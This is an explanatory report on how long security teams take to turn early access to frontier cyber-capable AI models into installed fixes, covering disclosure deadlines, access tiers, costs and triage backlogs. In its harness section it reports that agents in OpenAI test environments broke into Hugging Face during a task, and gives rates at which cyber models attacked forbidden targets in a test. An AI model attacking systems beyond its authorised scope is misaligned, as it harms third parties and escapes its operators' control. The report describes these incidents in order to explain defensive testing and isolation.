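# How long defenders take to turn access to frontier AI models into working cyber defences

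## The steps between access to a model and a working defence

Security teams use frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to search software for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Attackers could use the same models just as well, so some AI companies give selected defenders a new model before offering it to the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in widely used software.

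Those findings protect no one until somebody has checked them, written fixes and deployed them on the machines at risk. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted access to a quarantine, which gives people time to respond but does not cure the disease. How much of that time defenders use up depends on the deployment lag, which runs from a defender's first usable access to a model until a tested protection built with that model is running on the systems that need it.

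### Flaws, fixes and the people who handle them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use, for instance, to steal or alter data or take a service offline. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry, with a standard identifier, in the international list of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. For example, CVE-2026-5194 is a flaw that Mythos Preview detected in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to host a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The identifier lets a software company, a hospital and a maker of scanning tools confirm that they are referring to the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational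 Rules* (2024) direct the organisations that issue identifiers to do so whether or not a fix is available, so the date of a CVE doesn't reliably indicate when a patch was released.

A vendor's paid staff write the patch for a commercial product, while maintainers write it for an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Maintainers look after the project and decide which changes go into it. Many are volunteers, and a great deal of commercial software contains their code.

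### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Someone who finds a vulnerability in someone else's software has to decide whom to tell. Publishing it immediately alerts attackers as well as users. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and gives the software's owner time to fix it before the details are published.

Someone who finds a vulnerability usually gives the software's owner 90 days to patch it, then publishes the details even if there is still no patch. If a patch comes sooner, the convention, as Anthropic described it in May 2026, is to wait roughly another 45 days before publishing, so that users can install the patch first. This second wait varies by organisation, and the security firm Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 30 days. Finders set these conventions for themselves, and the CVE Program requires no particular disclosure policy.

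Anthropic's wording on disclosure can confuse even specialists. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that Anthropic promised in one sentence to share details after 90 days or when a patch was released, whichever came first, and in another to withhold full technical details for 45 days after a patch. The two promises are compatible if Anthropic publishes a short public notice with the patch and later releases the material that would help someone write an exploit.

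Both waits are getting shorter. Since 2021, Google's Project Zero, which looks for vulnerabilities in other companies' products, had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and then 30 more for the patch to reach users. It dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the flaw secret after the patch is released protects few people. The 90 days will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero chose to phase in the reduction after vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users while companies were still improving their repair processes.

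Three days later Anthropic announced its own cut, which applies to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a limit of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with technical details following 30 days after a patch. Earlier reports keep the 90-day limit, so the cases from 2026 ran under the old rules. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress and sets a target of seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

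A disclosure deadline is a poor guide to how long a fix took. In an example from Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor patches a flaw on day 47, but under the current rule Project Zero still publishes the details on day 90, as it would if the vendor had done nothing.

### Seven stages, and who acts in each

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the life of a vulnerability into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. This section adds an earlier stage, in which a team gets access to a frontier model that it can run on its own code. It also separates writing a fix from testing it, since different people often do the two jobs.

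1. Usable access. The model company approves the defender and opens an account. The defender obtains internal permission, connects the model to its tools and code, and gets a first run to work.
2. Search. The defender's security team, or the model company itself, runs the model over the software and collects possible flaws.
3. Triage. Security staff or an outside firm check whether each flaw is real, how severe it is and in what order to handle it. If the software belongs to someone else, they send a private report, and the vendor or maintainer checks the flaw again.
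4. Building. The vendor's programmers or the maintainer write a patch, perhaps from a draft by the model. Alternatively, a security team writes a detection rule.
5. Testing and review. The vendor or maintainer confirms that the patch removes the flaw and breaks nothing else. The authors of a detection rule check that it catches attacks without too many false alarms.
6. Release. The vendor or maintainer publishes a new version, usually with a notice to users.
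7. Installation. The organisation that runs the software puts the new version on its machines.

The model company has a lot of influence over the first two stages and very little over the last. Most of the delay in between occurs when work passes from one party to another. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and four partner bodies, suggests that even a well-run programme allow two to three business days to acknowledge a report. Some organisations have fewer handovers. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* mentions cloud companies, which may both write and run the vulnerable software. Those that do can handle a flaw from triage to installing the fix without involving another organisation, whereas a hospital that depends on a volunteer's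 software library cannot.

Developers test a patch before release. System administrators then test it again, because a patch that works in general may still break their own set-up. They also have to find a time when the system can go down. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024 as the kind of accident this testing is meant to prevent.

Besides patching, defenders can protect systems with detection tools. A detection rule describes signs of an attack, such as an odd sequence of network requests, and security software raises an alarm or blocks the traffic when it detects them. The rule does not fix the flaw, and a skilled attacker may evade it, but an organisation can switch one on without waiting for the vendor. Other stopgaps include changing a configuration or turning off the vulnerable feature until a patch is ready. AI can also help staff sort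 alarms and respond to intrusions. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the strongest results for AI in monitoring and repair still come from controlled or pilot settings.

### One flaw, many lags

Two people can correctly measure how long the same case took and get very different numbers. In a fictional example, a bank's security team gets early access to a model and uses it to find a flaw in an open-source library on the bank's payment servers.

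- 1 March: the model company announces its early-access programme.
- 15 March: it grants the bank access.
- 29 March: after two weeks of internal approvals and set-up, the team completes its first working run.
- 2 April: the model flags the flaw.
- 12 April: the team has confirmed the flaw and reports it to the library's maintainer.
- 26 April: the maintainer finishes a patch and adds it to the project's public code.
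- 6 May: after testing and review, the maintainer releases a new version.
- 5 June: the bank, having run its own tests, installs the new version on its payment servers.

Days elapsed, by where the clock starts and stops:

| Clock starts at | Patch written (26 April) | Patch released (6 May) | Patch installed (5 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement (1 March) | 56 | 66 | 96 |
| Access granted (15 March) | 42 | 52 | 82 |
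| First working run (29 March) | 28 | 38 | 68 |
| Report to maintainer (12 April) | 14 | 24 | 54 |

The deployment lag here is 68 days, from the first working run to installation. A press release about the maintainer could truthfully report a patch in 14 days, and a critic of the programme could truthfully say that the bank stayed exposed for 96 days after the announcement. The 14-day figure is a fair measure of the maintainer, who knew nothing before 12 April, but it leaves out most of the time the bank was exposed.

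Counting detection as a defence gives another possible answer. If the bank's team had switched on a working detection rule on 20 April, it would have had its first protection after 22 days, though the flaw would have remained until day 68. "Installed" also needs a definition in any organisation with more than a handful of machines, because installation on the first, median and last servers may be months apart.

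The final stretch, between the release of a fix and its installation, matters most to an attacker. Silvanovich calls this the patch gap, and in this case it lasts 30 days. For open-source software, the exposure begins when the fix appears in public code, so an attacker watching the library's code would have had 40 days. The new disclosure rules also affect the bank's exposure. With a 45-day wait after release, full technical details would have come out on 20 June, fifteen days after the bank installed the fix. With a 30-day wait, they come out on 5 June, the day of installation, and any delay would have left the bank running vulnerable software after instructions for exploiting it were public.

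Real statistics have the same ambiguity. Anthropic runs a public dashboard that counts the open-source vulnerabilities its models have found and how many have been "patched upstream", meaning in the project's own code. The dashboard defines these patches as fixes that maintainers have created and released, and adds that users may not have installed them widely. Under the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, a patch need only have landed since the report. In the bank's case, the fix meets these two definitions ten days apart, and neither requires it to be installed on the payment servers.

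### Why averages over finished cases mislead

Suppose researchers report 100 flaws on the same day. After 45 days, maintainers have fixed 14 of them, taking 14 days on average. Averaging only the fixed flaws makes it seem that a flaw normally takes two weeks to fix, even though 86 of the 100 are still open after 45 days.

If all 100 flaws are ranked from the fastest fix to the slowest, the median lies between the 50th and the 51st. Both are among the 86 flaws still open after 45 days, so the median time to a fix is more than 45 days. Nobody can calculate the mean over all 100 yet, but it will be at least about 41 days. That is the result if maintainers had closed every open case on day 45, or (14 × 14 + 86 × 45) / 100. The 14-day average covers only the flaws already fixed, which may well be the easy ones.

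The error is worst when a programme is young. If half of all flaws take 10 days to fix and the other half take 100, every case finished after a month is a 10-day case, so the average is 10 days. After 100 days, the average is 55. It rises because the slow cases have had time to finish, not because maintainers have slowed down. Most early-access programmes date from 2026, so their averages could have this error.

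Medical statisticians routinely count patients who are still alive when a trial ends as having survived at least that long. The same method works for flaws that are still open when the data end. For each day, analysts calculate what share of the flaws open at the start of the day were still open at the end. They then multiply the daily shares together to get the proportion still open over time. In the example, this proportion falls from 100% to 86% by day 45. Because it never reaches 50%, the median can only be reported as "more than 45 days".

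Anthropic's figures from 22 May 2026 resemble the invented ones. Anthropic wrote that high- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. It estimated that it had reported 530 such bugs, of which maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. The company did not specify which bugs the average covered. If it covered only the patched ones, the typical bug was taking longer than two weeks, but calculating how much longer would require the date of each report. Anthropic attributed the low count to many reports still being recent, some maintainers fixing flaws without announcing it, and maintainers having too much to do.

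The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is also an imperfect measure, because each batch of new reports lowers it. By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, about 12%. Fixes may have stalled, or reports may have kept arriving faster than maintainers could close them. Distinguishing between the two would require the dates of each report and its fix, if any.

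## Getting access that a security team can use

Besides approval from the model company, a security team needs permission to send its code to an outside provider, money for computing, software to run the model on its tasks, and people who can judge the output. The time spent arranging these comes before the first working run, so it doesn't count towards the deployment lag, but it does use up part of any head start.

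### How the programmes opened in 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. The eleven outside launch partners included Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for "several weeks", so they must have started in March. Counting from the launch date therefore understates how long these partners took. Anthropic did not say when each one started.

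About 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries, joined the list on 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, so not all of them got it that day. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously let vetted users work with less capable models with fewer refusals. The merged programme has three tiers, and Glasswing members moved to the highest.

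OpenAI began two months before Glasswing and took a different approach. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, describes a programme that checks who the user is and then relaxes the safeguards that block security work. On 14 April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse less. In May it launched Daybreak, a wider set of security products, and on 10 August it divided access into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends that most defenders use Daybreak Blue, which offers general models with looser safeguards. Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models for work such as developing exploits.

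GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, was more restricted at first. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that OpenAI offered it only to selected Daybreak Red customers and promised it to the rest of that tier "over the coming weeks". Google had also given vetted defenders priority when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September.

### When comparable models reached the public

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, about 16 days after Glasswing's launch. Security testing suggested it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). A Glasswing partner that began in mid-March would have had a head start of five to six weeks.

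The public version came with restrictions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how GPT-5.5 responded when asked for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a scanner or detection rules instead. The same model wrote the exploit for a verified defender, along with a test server to run it against.

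Anthropic took longer to offer a public model of this class. Claude Fable 5 gave the public broad access to the model behind Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but it blocked "dual-use" cyber work, which could serve attack or defence. The unofficial site mythos.one dates the release to 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing's launch and one week after the June expansion. Those who joined in June therefore had little head start on the public, and their main advantage was permission to do more with the model.

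### From approval to a first useful run

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the following conditions for the tiers that opened in October. A penetration test is an authorised simulated attack.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Security controls | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Triage, malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least weekly | 2 days |
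| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Stronger login, background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing traffic | 2 weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection | None |

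The last column gives targets, and Anthropic has not published actual waiting times alongside them. It says high demand has pushed waits in the middle tier past the target. It reviews applications for the top tier in depth with the US government and gives applicants access to a lower tier in the meantime if they qualify. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

After approval, an administrator usually has to assign access to particular staff or projects before they can use the model. For customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, Mythos starts about five business days after approval, so a team seeking Defense Access that way would wait around nine days even if Anthropic met its target. Customers with a committed contract must also complete a form and accept a separate offer in the cloud company's marketplace.

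OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a similar sequence. The organisation fills in a form, and an identity-checking company, Persona, verifies the business. OpenAI then decides which tier the organisation qualifies for, and a purchase does not guarantee access. An administrator turns on access for named users or projects, and the team sends a test request. The guide gives no time for the review, only the 10 to 15 minutes that a changed setting takes to apply.

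A team can also complete every step and find that it has the wrong tier. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of these requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue is intended for work such as reviewing code and checking patches, so a team that needs an exploit to prove a flaw is real would have to apply again for Red.

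Source code can be among a company's most closely guarded property, and both programmes' data retention terms complicate the decision to share it. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless they have an exemption. It is working on an option that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but this isn't generally available yet. OpenAI's approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy, so customers have to request it separately. A bank or hospital may need its lawyers to settle these terms before anyone uploads a file, and neither company's guidance estimates how long that takes.

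**Paying for computing.** Glasswing began with up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (short fragments of text) read and $125 per million written for Mythos Preview. At those rates, a search that read 200 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $6,250. Models may reread the same code many times while testing an idea, so the cost depends on how thorough the search is as well as on the size of the program. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* lists lower prices of $10 and $50 for the later 5.1 generation, so the same search would cost $2,500.

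**Building the harness.** A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a workflow. OpenAI's ready-made harness, Codex Security, works out how an attacker might approach a particular codebase, explores those routes, tests suspected flaws in an isolated copy of the software and proposes patches for a person to review. A team that builds its own harness must make it do the same, and must also get the team's software to compile and run in isolation, which can be hard with old or unusual systems.

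The isolation also protects other people. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI later built a test that surrounds a difficult assignment with easy targets that the model is not allowed to attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, as Riley reported. With safety instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in bounds in every run. OpenAI still advises customers to keep security agents away from sensitive production systems and the open internet.

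Security teams can now start with existing tools. In June, Anthropic began sharing the tools it had developed for Glasswing partners with trusted security teams that request them. Since 21 August, its enterprise customers have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a scanning product that returns findings and suggested fixes but doesn't let users prompt the model directly. An administrator enables it, and a user selects the code to scan. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) doesn't say how long customers take to get a first useful result.

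**Finding people to read the output.** OpenAI tells customers to choose who will run the first job and who will review it before they begin, and to start with a small piece of code or a narrow set of alerts. Even the large organisations in Glasswing worked with outside firms to check what the model found. A company with one overworked administrator can pass the identity check in days and still have nobody to check the results.

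There is little evidence on how long the whole sequence takes. Anthropic wrote in June that every Glasswing member had begun using Mythos Preview at large scale "within the first weeks". That is encouraging, but it is the company's description of its own programme, it doesn't show how the time varied between members, and the first members were mostly organisations with strong engineering teams. SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model took less than a day to complete work that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. This describes the time spent on a task after the team was already set up to use the model. Measuring this stage would require both the approval date and the date of the first useful run, and neither account gives both.

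### What the restricted models add

Waiting for a restricted model would matter less if public models could do most of the same work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reported that sophisticated harnesses were drawing stronger cyber capabilities from existing models by giving them more computing time, but it did not measure the effect. It also reported that Codex Security had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities by 14 April, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber. Glasswing's total of more than ten thousand is for flaws found, not fixed. The two figures show that defenders could get a lot done without Mythos Preview, but they cover different software, so they can't show what share of its findings a public model would have matched.

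OpenAI's comparisons of its own models support this for some tasks. It intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working exploits and at judging the severity of new ones. Irregular, an AI security lab, found that GPT-6 Cyber and the general model it was built on performed similarly, except on long tasks with many steps.

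Some evidence suggests that access to the strongest models does matter. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored substantially higher than its next-best model on a cybersecurity benchmark, and the SpecterOps account suggests that a better model can revive stalled work. Restricted access probably matters most to specialists who investigate difficult flaws or have to demonstrate an exploit. An organisation that has never scanned its own code with a good public model has less reason to blame delays on restricted access.

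### Who waits longest

Hospitals and utilities were poorly represented in Glasswing's first group. Power, water and healthcare organisations joined in larger numbers in the June expansion, eight weeks after the launch, but still had to meet the security requirements. Many such organisations also rely on outside security firms, which need their own approval. Anthropic requires a firm that wants to use Claude on a client's behalf to qualify for a tier and then apply separately for each service it offers, with a target turnaround of about one week. OpenAI bars customers from using ordinary Daybreak access to serve clients and directs them to a partner programme.

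Small security companies have to provide more proof. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar evidence can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent report, contract or client reference. Even if Anthropic reviews applications quickly, a good firm founded six months ago doesn't qualify by this route.

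Individuals, including independent researchers and many volunteer maintainers, can get Defense Access from Anthropic, with its two-day target, or Daybreak Blue from OpenAI, but they can't normally get the higher tiers. This matters more as new models arrive, because Blue loosens OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra. Individuals with Blue can use the newer models if their account offers them, but they meet the same refusals as users without special access. In September, OpenAI also began requiring individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, which is a small expense compared with the time a volunteer spends on applications and set-up.

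Organisations in countries outside the programmes have no stated date for getting access. Anthropic did not name the 15 or more countries in its June group and said only that it intended to expand its geographical reach much further. Governments can also interrupt access after a company has granted it. Anthropic disclosed that the US government issued an export-control directive in 2026 to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to enterprise customers by 21 August, so the suspension was not permanent, but a hospital that had built its checks around the model would have needed a substitute during the suspension.

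### Who should be admitted

The argument for giving defenders access first predates Mythos Preview. Developers can influence who first gets a tool that finds vulnerabilities, even though they can't make it work only for honest people. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed three forms of "differential access": promoting wide access to lower-risk capabilities, vetting users of riskier ones, and withholding the most dangerous from everyone except a few trusted defenders. Glasswing came close to the last option. Simon Willison, a software developer who has no part in the programme, wrote on launch day that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

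Such a policy favours organisations that are already strong. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that a head start helps large companies audit their systems, but notes that those companies depend on open-source projects without corporate security budgets. The maintainers of those projects receive reports of flaws found by other people's models, whether or not they have access themselves. In April, OpenAI made a related argument against Anthropic's approach, writing that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective identity checks that it could automate. By November it was choosing individual customers for GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk. Automated identity checks are easier to justify when a wrongly admitted user can do only limited damage.

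Anthropic's main reply is that a few well-chosen partners protect many others. It estimated that, for most of the partners that joined in June, a major attack on the partner's code could affect more than 100 million people. If a partner fixes a flaw in a widely used product, a small clinic can benefit without applying for access to the model. This is a good reason to give software makers early access, but the clinic still has to install the fix, and it remains exposed to flaws in its own configuration and in software that no partner maintains.

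Partners can also share what they learn, although Glasswing's rules initially limited this. US Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic in May that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic loosened the rules that month so that partners could share important information outside the programme (Quartz, 2026). This removed a drawback of selective access that had little to do with keeping the model from attackers.

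Both companies have since tried to reach organisations that the first rounds missed. They are building their models into security vendors' products, so that customers can receive patches or alerts without direct access to the models. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups including local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and open-source maintainers. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. Credits don't give maintainers more time, however. Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits, helps more with that by supplying experts to check findings and test patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that the programme reaches 65 open-source projects. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need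 the most advanced cyber tools, when Glasswing had about 200 members.

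## Checking and ranking what the model finds

A model can produce suspected flaws much faster than people can check them. A security team that forwards them unchecked leaves the checking to the software's maintainers. In May 2026 Anthropic called human triage and review "the rate limiting step" in its scan of open-source software, and the statement was still on its dashboard in November.

### One finding, step by step

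In the fictional bank example, triage takes ten days, from 2 to 12 April. Suppose the flaw, according to the model, is that the library copies each customer's name into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length, so a very long name would overwrite the adjacent memory.

The team first checks that the bank runs the affected code, because there is little point in investigating it otherwise. CERT/CC similarly advises anyone who receives reports to decide whether a report would be in scope if it were true before judging whether it is true. Next, an analyst tries to reproduce the flaw by installing the same version of the library on an isolated machine and giving it a very long name. If the library crashes, the flaw is probably real. If nothing happens, the model's finding may be wrong, or it may depend on a set-up that differs from the analyst's.

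A crash on a test machine doesn't prove that an attacker could cause one, so the analyst traces how names reach the library. If the bank's website cuts every name to 60 characters, an outsider can't get a longer one to the library. The bank is safe for now, but another company that uses the library without such a limit may not be. The analyst may also conclude that the finding is an ordinary bug that the maintainer should fix but that doesn't help an attacker.

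Severity depends on what an attacker could gain and how easily. A flaw that lets a long name crash the payment service is less serious than one that lets a stranger run programs on the server. Many teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to standard questions into a score from 0 to 10 and a label from low to critical.

The analyst also looks for duplicates and existing fixes. One programming mistake can cause crashes in several places, and a model may report each crash separately. Another researcher may have reported the flaw already, or the maintainer may have fixed it in a newer version. CISA compares each new report with existing ones during its first analysis, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. Finally, the analyst writes a report that explains the flaw and how to reproduce it. Anthropic also suggests a fix where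 it can, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

### The funnel in May 2026

The most detailed public figures on triage come from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. Anthropic published these numbers on 22 May:

| Step | Findings | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged a candidate, any severity | 23,019 | |
| Model rated it high or critical | 6,202 | 27% |
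| People assessed it | 1,752 | 28% |
| They judged it valid | 1,587 | 91% |
| They confirmed it as high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |

The count drops from 6,202 to 1,752 because reviewers were in short supply and had not yet assessed the other 4,450 findings that the model considered serious. The last two rows reflect the model's mistakes. Reviewers rejected 165 findings and lowered the severity rating of another 493, so the model was right about both the flaw and its severity in 62% of the cases they assessed. Anthropic applied that percentage to all 6,202 findings and estimated that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. This assumes that the unreviewed findings are as accurate as the reviewed ones.

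Six outside security firms did most of this work, and Anthropic handled a small number of cases itself. Anthropic had still not reported 827 confirmed vulnerabilities that it considered high or critical. It had also sent maintainers 1,129 unchecked findings of all severities at their request, though other maintainers asked it to slow down.

### The queue since May

In September, VulnCheck audited Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. While a finding's details are secret, its entry carries a hash, a code computed from the finding's text, so that readers can check later that nobody has altered the text. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,736 entries, about a tenth of the 26,153 findings that Anthropic then claimed.

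In 18 cases, the maintainer had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Triage includes a search for existing fixes, but a fix can arrive while a confirmed finding waits to be reported. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, had already described one such case at OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where the security company AISLE found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity expects more of these cases as findings age. Users are no worse off when someone else fixes a flaw first, but the reviewers' time is wasted, and an attacker could also find the flaw before it is reported.

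Anthropic's dashboard gives later counts, which cover all severities:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Firms judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Anthropic or the firms reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Anthropic reported without this review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |

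The dashboard doesn't show how long findings wait for review, but its counts allow a rough estimate. The firms reviewed 4,476 findings in the 23.4 weeks between the two dates, or about 191 a week. On 2 November, 31,590 candidates were still unreviewed. At 191 a week, reviewing them would take about 165 weeks, or a little over three years. Without the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers unreviewed, it would take about 2.8 years.

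In June, Garrity used a different method and estimated 2.4 years. He divided all 23,019 candidates by the rate at which Anthropic was sending reports, including unreviewed reports. He noted that many candidates might be rejected in triage and so wouldn't need to be reported. They would still need a review, so this caveat matters less for an estimate that uses the review rate.

Both estimates assume that the model stops finding flaws, but the number of candidates rose by about 638 a week between May and November, more than three times the rate of review. Some of that rise may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. The May total covered only Mythos Preview, while the November total includes other Claude models and goes back to November 2025. Up to VulnCheck's audit, the number of candidates rose by a little over 200 a week, still slightly faster than the average rate of review.

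The queue is less alarming if reviewers take the most serious findings first, as Anthropic says it tries to do, because a low-severity bug that waits three years may do little harm. The 4,476 reviews since May would have been just enough to cover the 4,450 serious candidates waiting then. More serious candidates have arrived since, so some are probably still in the queue.

More reviewers wouldn't solve the whole problem. The firms had judged 1,259 more findings valid than had gone to maintainers after review in May, and 4,147 more by November. Some of these are duplicates, which don't need reporting, but Anthropic says many are real bugs that it hasn't reported because of limited capacity. Faster review would add to this backlog unless Anthropic and its partners could also write and send more reports.

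Maintainers are falling behind too. They had acknowledged 91% of Anthropic's reports in May and 71% in November, though some of the later reports may have been too recent for a reply. Maintainers had also received more reports than the table shows, because Anthropic lowered its November totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of its own. About 63% of the reports still in the count had gone straight to maintainers without passing through the outside firms. In May, Anthropic said maintainers had requested these direct reports. By November, it gave such requests as only one of its reasons for sending them.

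### Are the findings real?

A true-positive rate of 94% is excellent for any method of finding vulnerabilities, and some experts doubt it. Part of the disagreement is about what the figure measures, which is the share of reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real. That includes flaws that were already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. A maintainer may decline to fix a bug because attackers can't normally reach the code, or because the project never promised protection against that kind of attack. Anthropic counts such bugs as true positives because the firms often can't know what the maintainer will decide. It calls the total "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable.

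Garrity questions the rate because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This isn't strong evidence, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to the finding gives it a new hash, and a low number of fixes may mean only that maintainers are slow. Garrity also lists questions that maintainers are best placed to answer, such as whether the faulty component is reachable and whether the problem falls within the project's security boundary. This is a better argument, because a firm that works on hundreds of unfamiliar projects will sometimes get the answers wrong.

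He also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. The dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, while the ledger listed 202, and two lists within the ledger had different numbers of CVEs. These discrepancies are a reason to give little weight to small changes in the totals, but they don't make the flaws less real.

The security expert Bruce Schneier had raised a broader objection in June. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he accepted that Mythos Preview was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic withheld the details under coordinated disclosure. It has since published many more findings, and outsiders will be able to use the hashes to check the rest as they come out. However, the ledger leaves out the candidates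 that the firms rejected, so outsiders can't use it to check the 94%.

### How serious are they?

There is more data on the dispute over severity. Garrity compared the ledger entries rated by both Claude and the software's maintainer. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and maintainers only 51.3%. He suspects that Claude makes a generic judgement without expert instructions on how to rate severity, but he couldn't check because the ledger omits the CVSS answers behind each rating. Anthropic attributes the gap to maintainers applying project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it makes its assessment.

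Anthropic's own comparison looks much better for the model. It covers 1,868 findings that both Claude and an outside firm had rated, and the two chose the same severity label for 88% of them. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms put 1,373, or 96%, in those two categories. They agreed less often on the critical label alone, giving it to 170 of the 302 findings that Claude had called critical.

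The 96% probably overstates the model's accuracy. In May, reviewers had confirmed the severity of only 69% of the valid findings that Claude rated high or critical. The later comparison covers only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic prioritises reporting serious ones, so findings whose severity a firm had lowered were less likely to be included. Garrity's figures also have a selection problem, because they depend on maintainers having published a rating.

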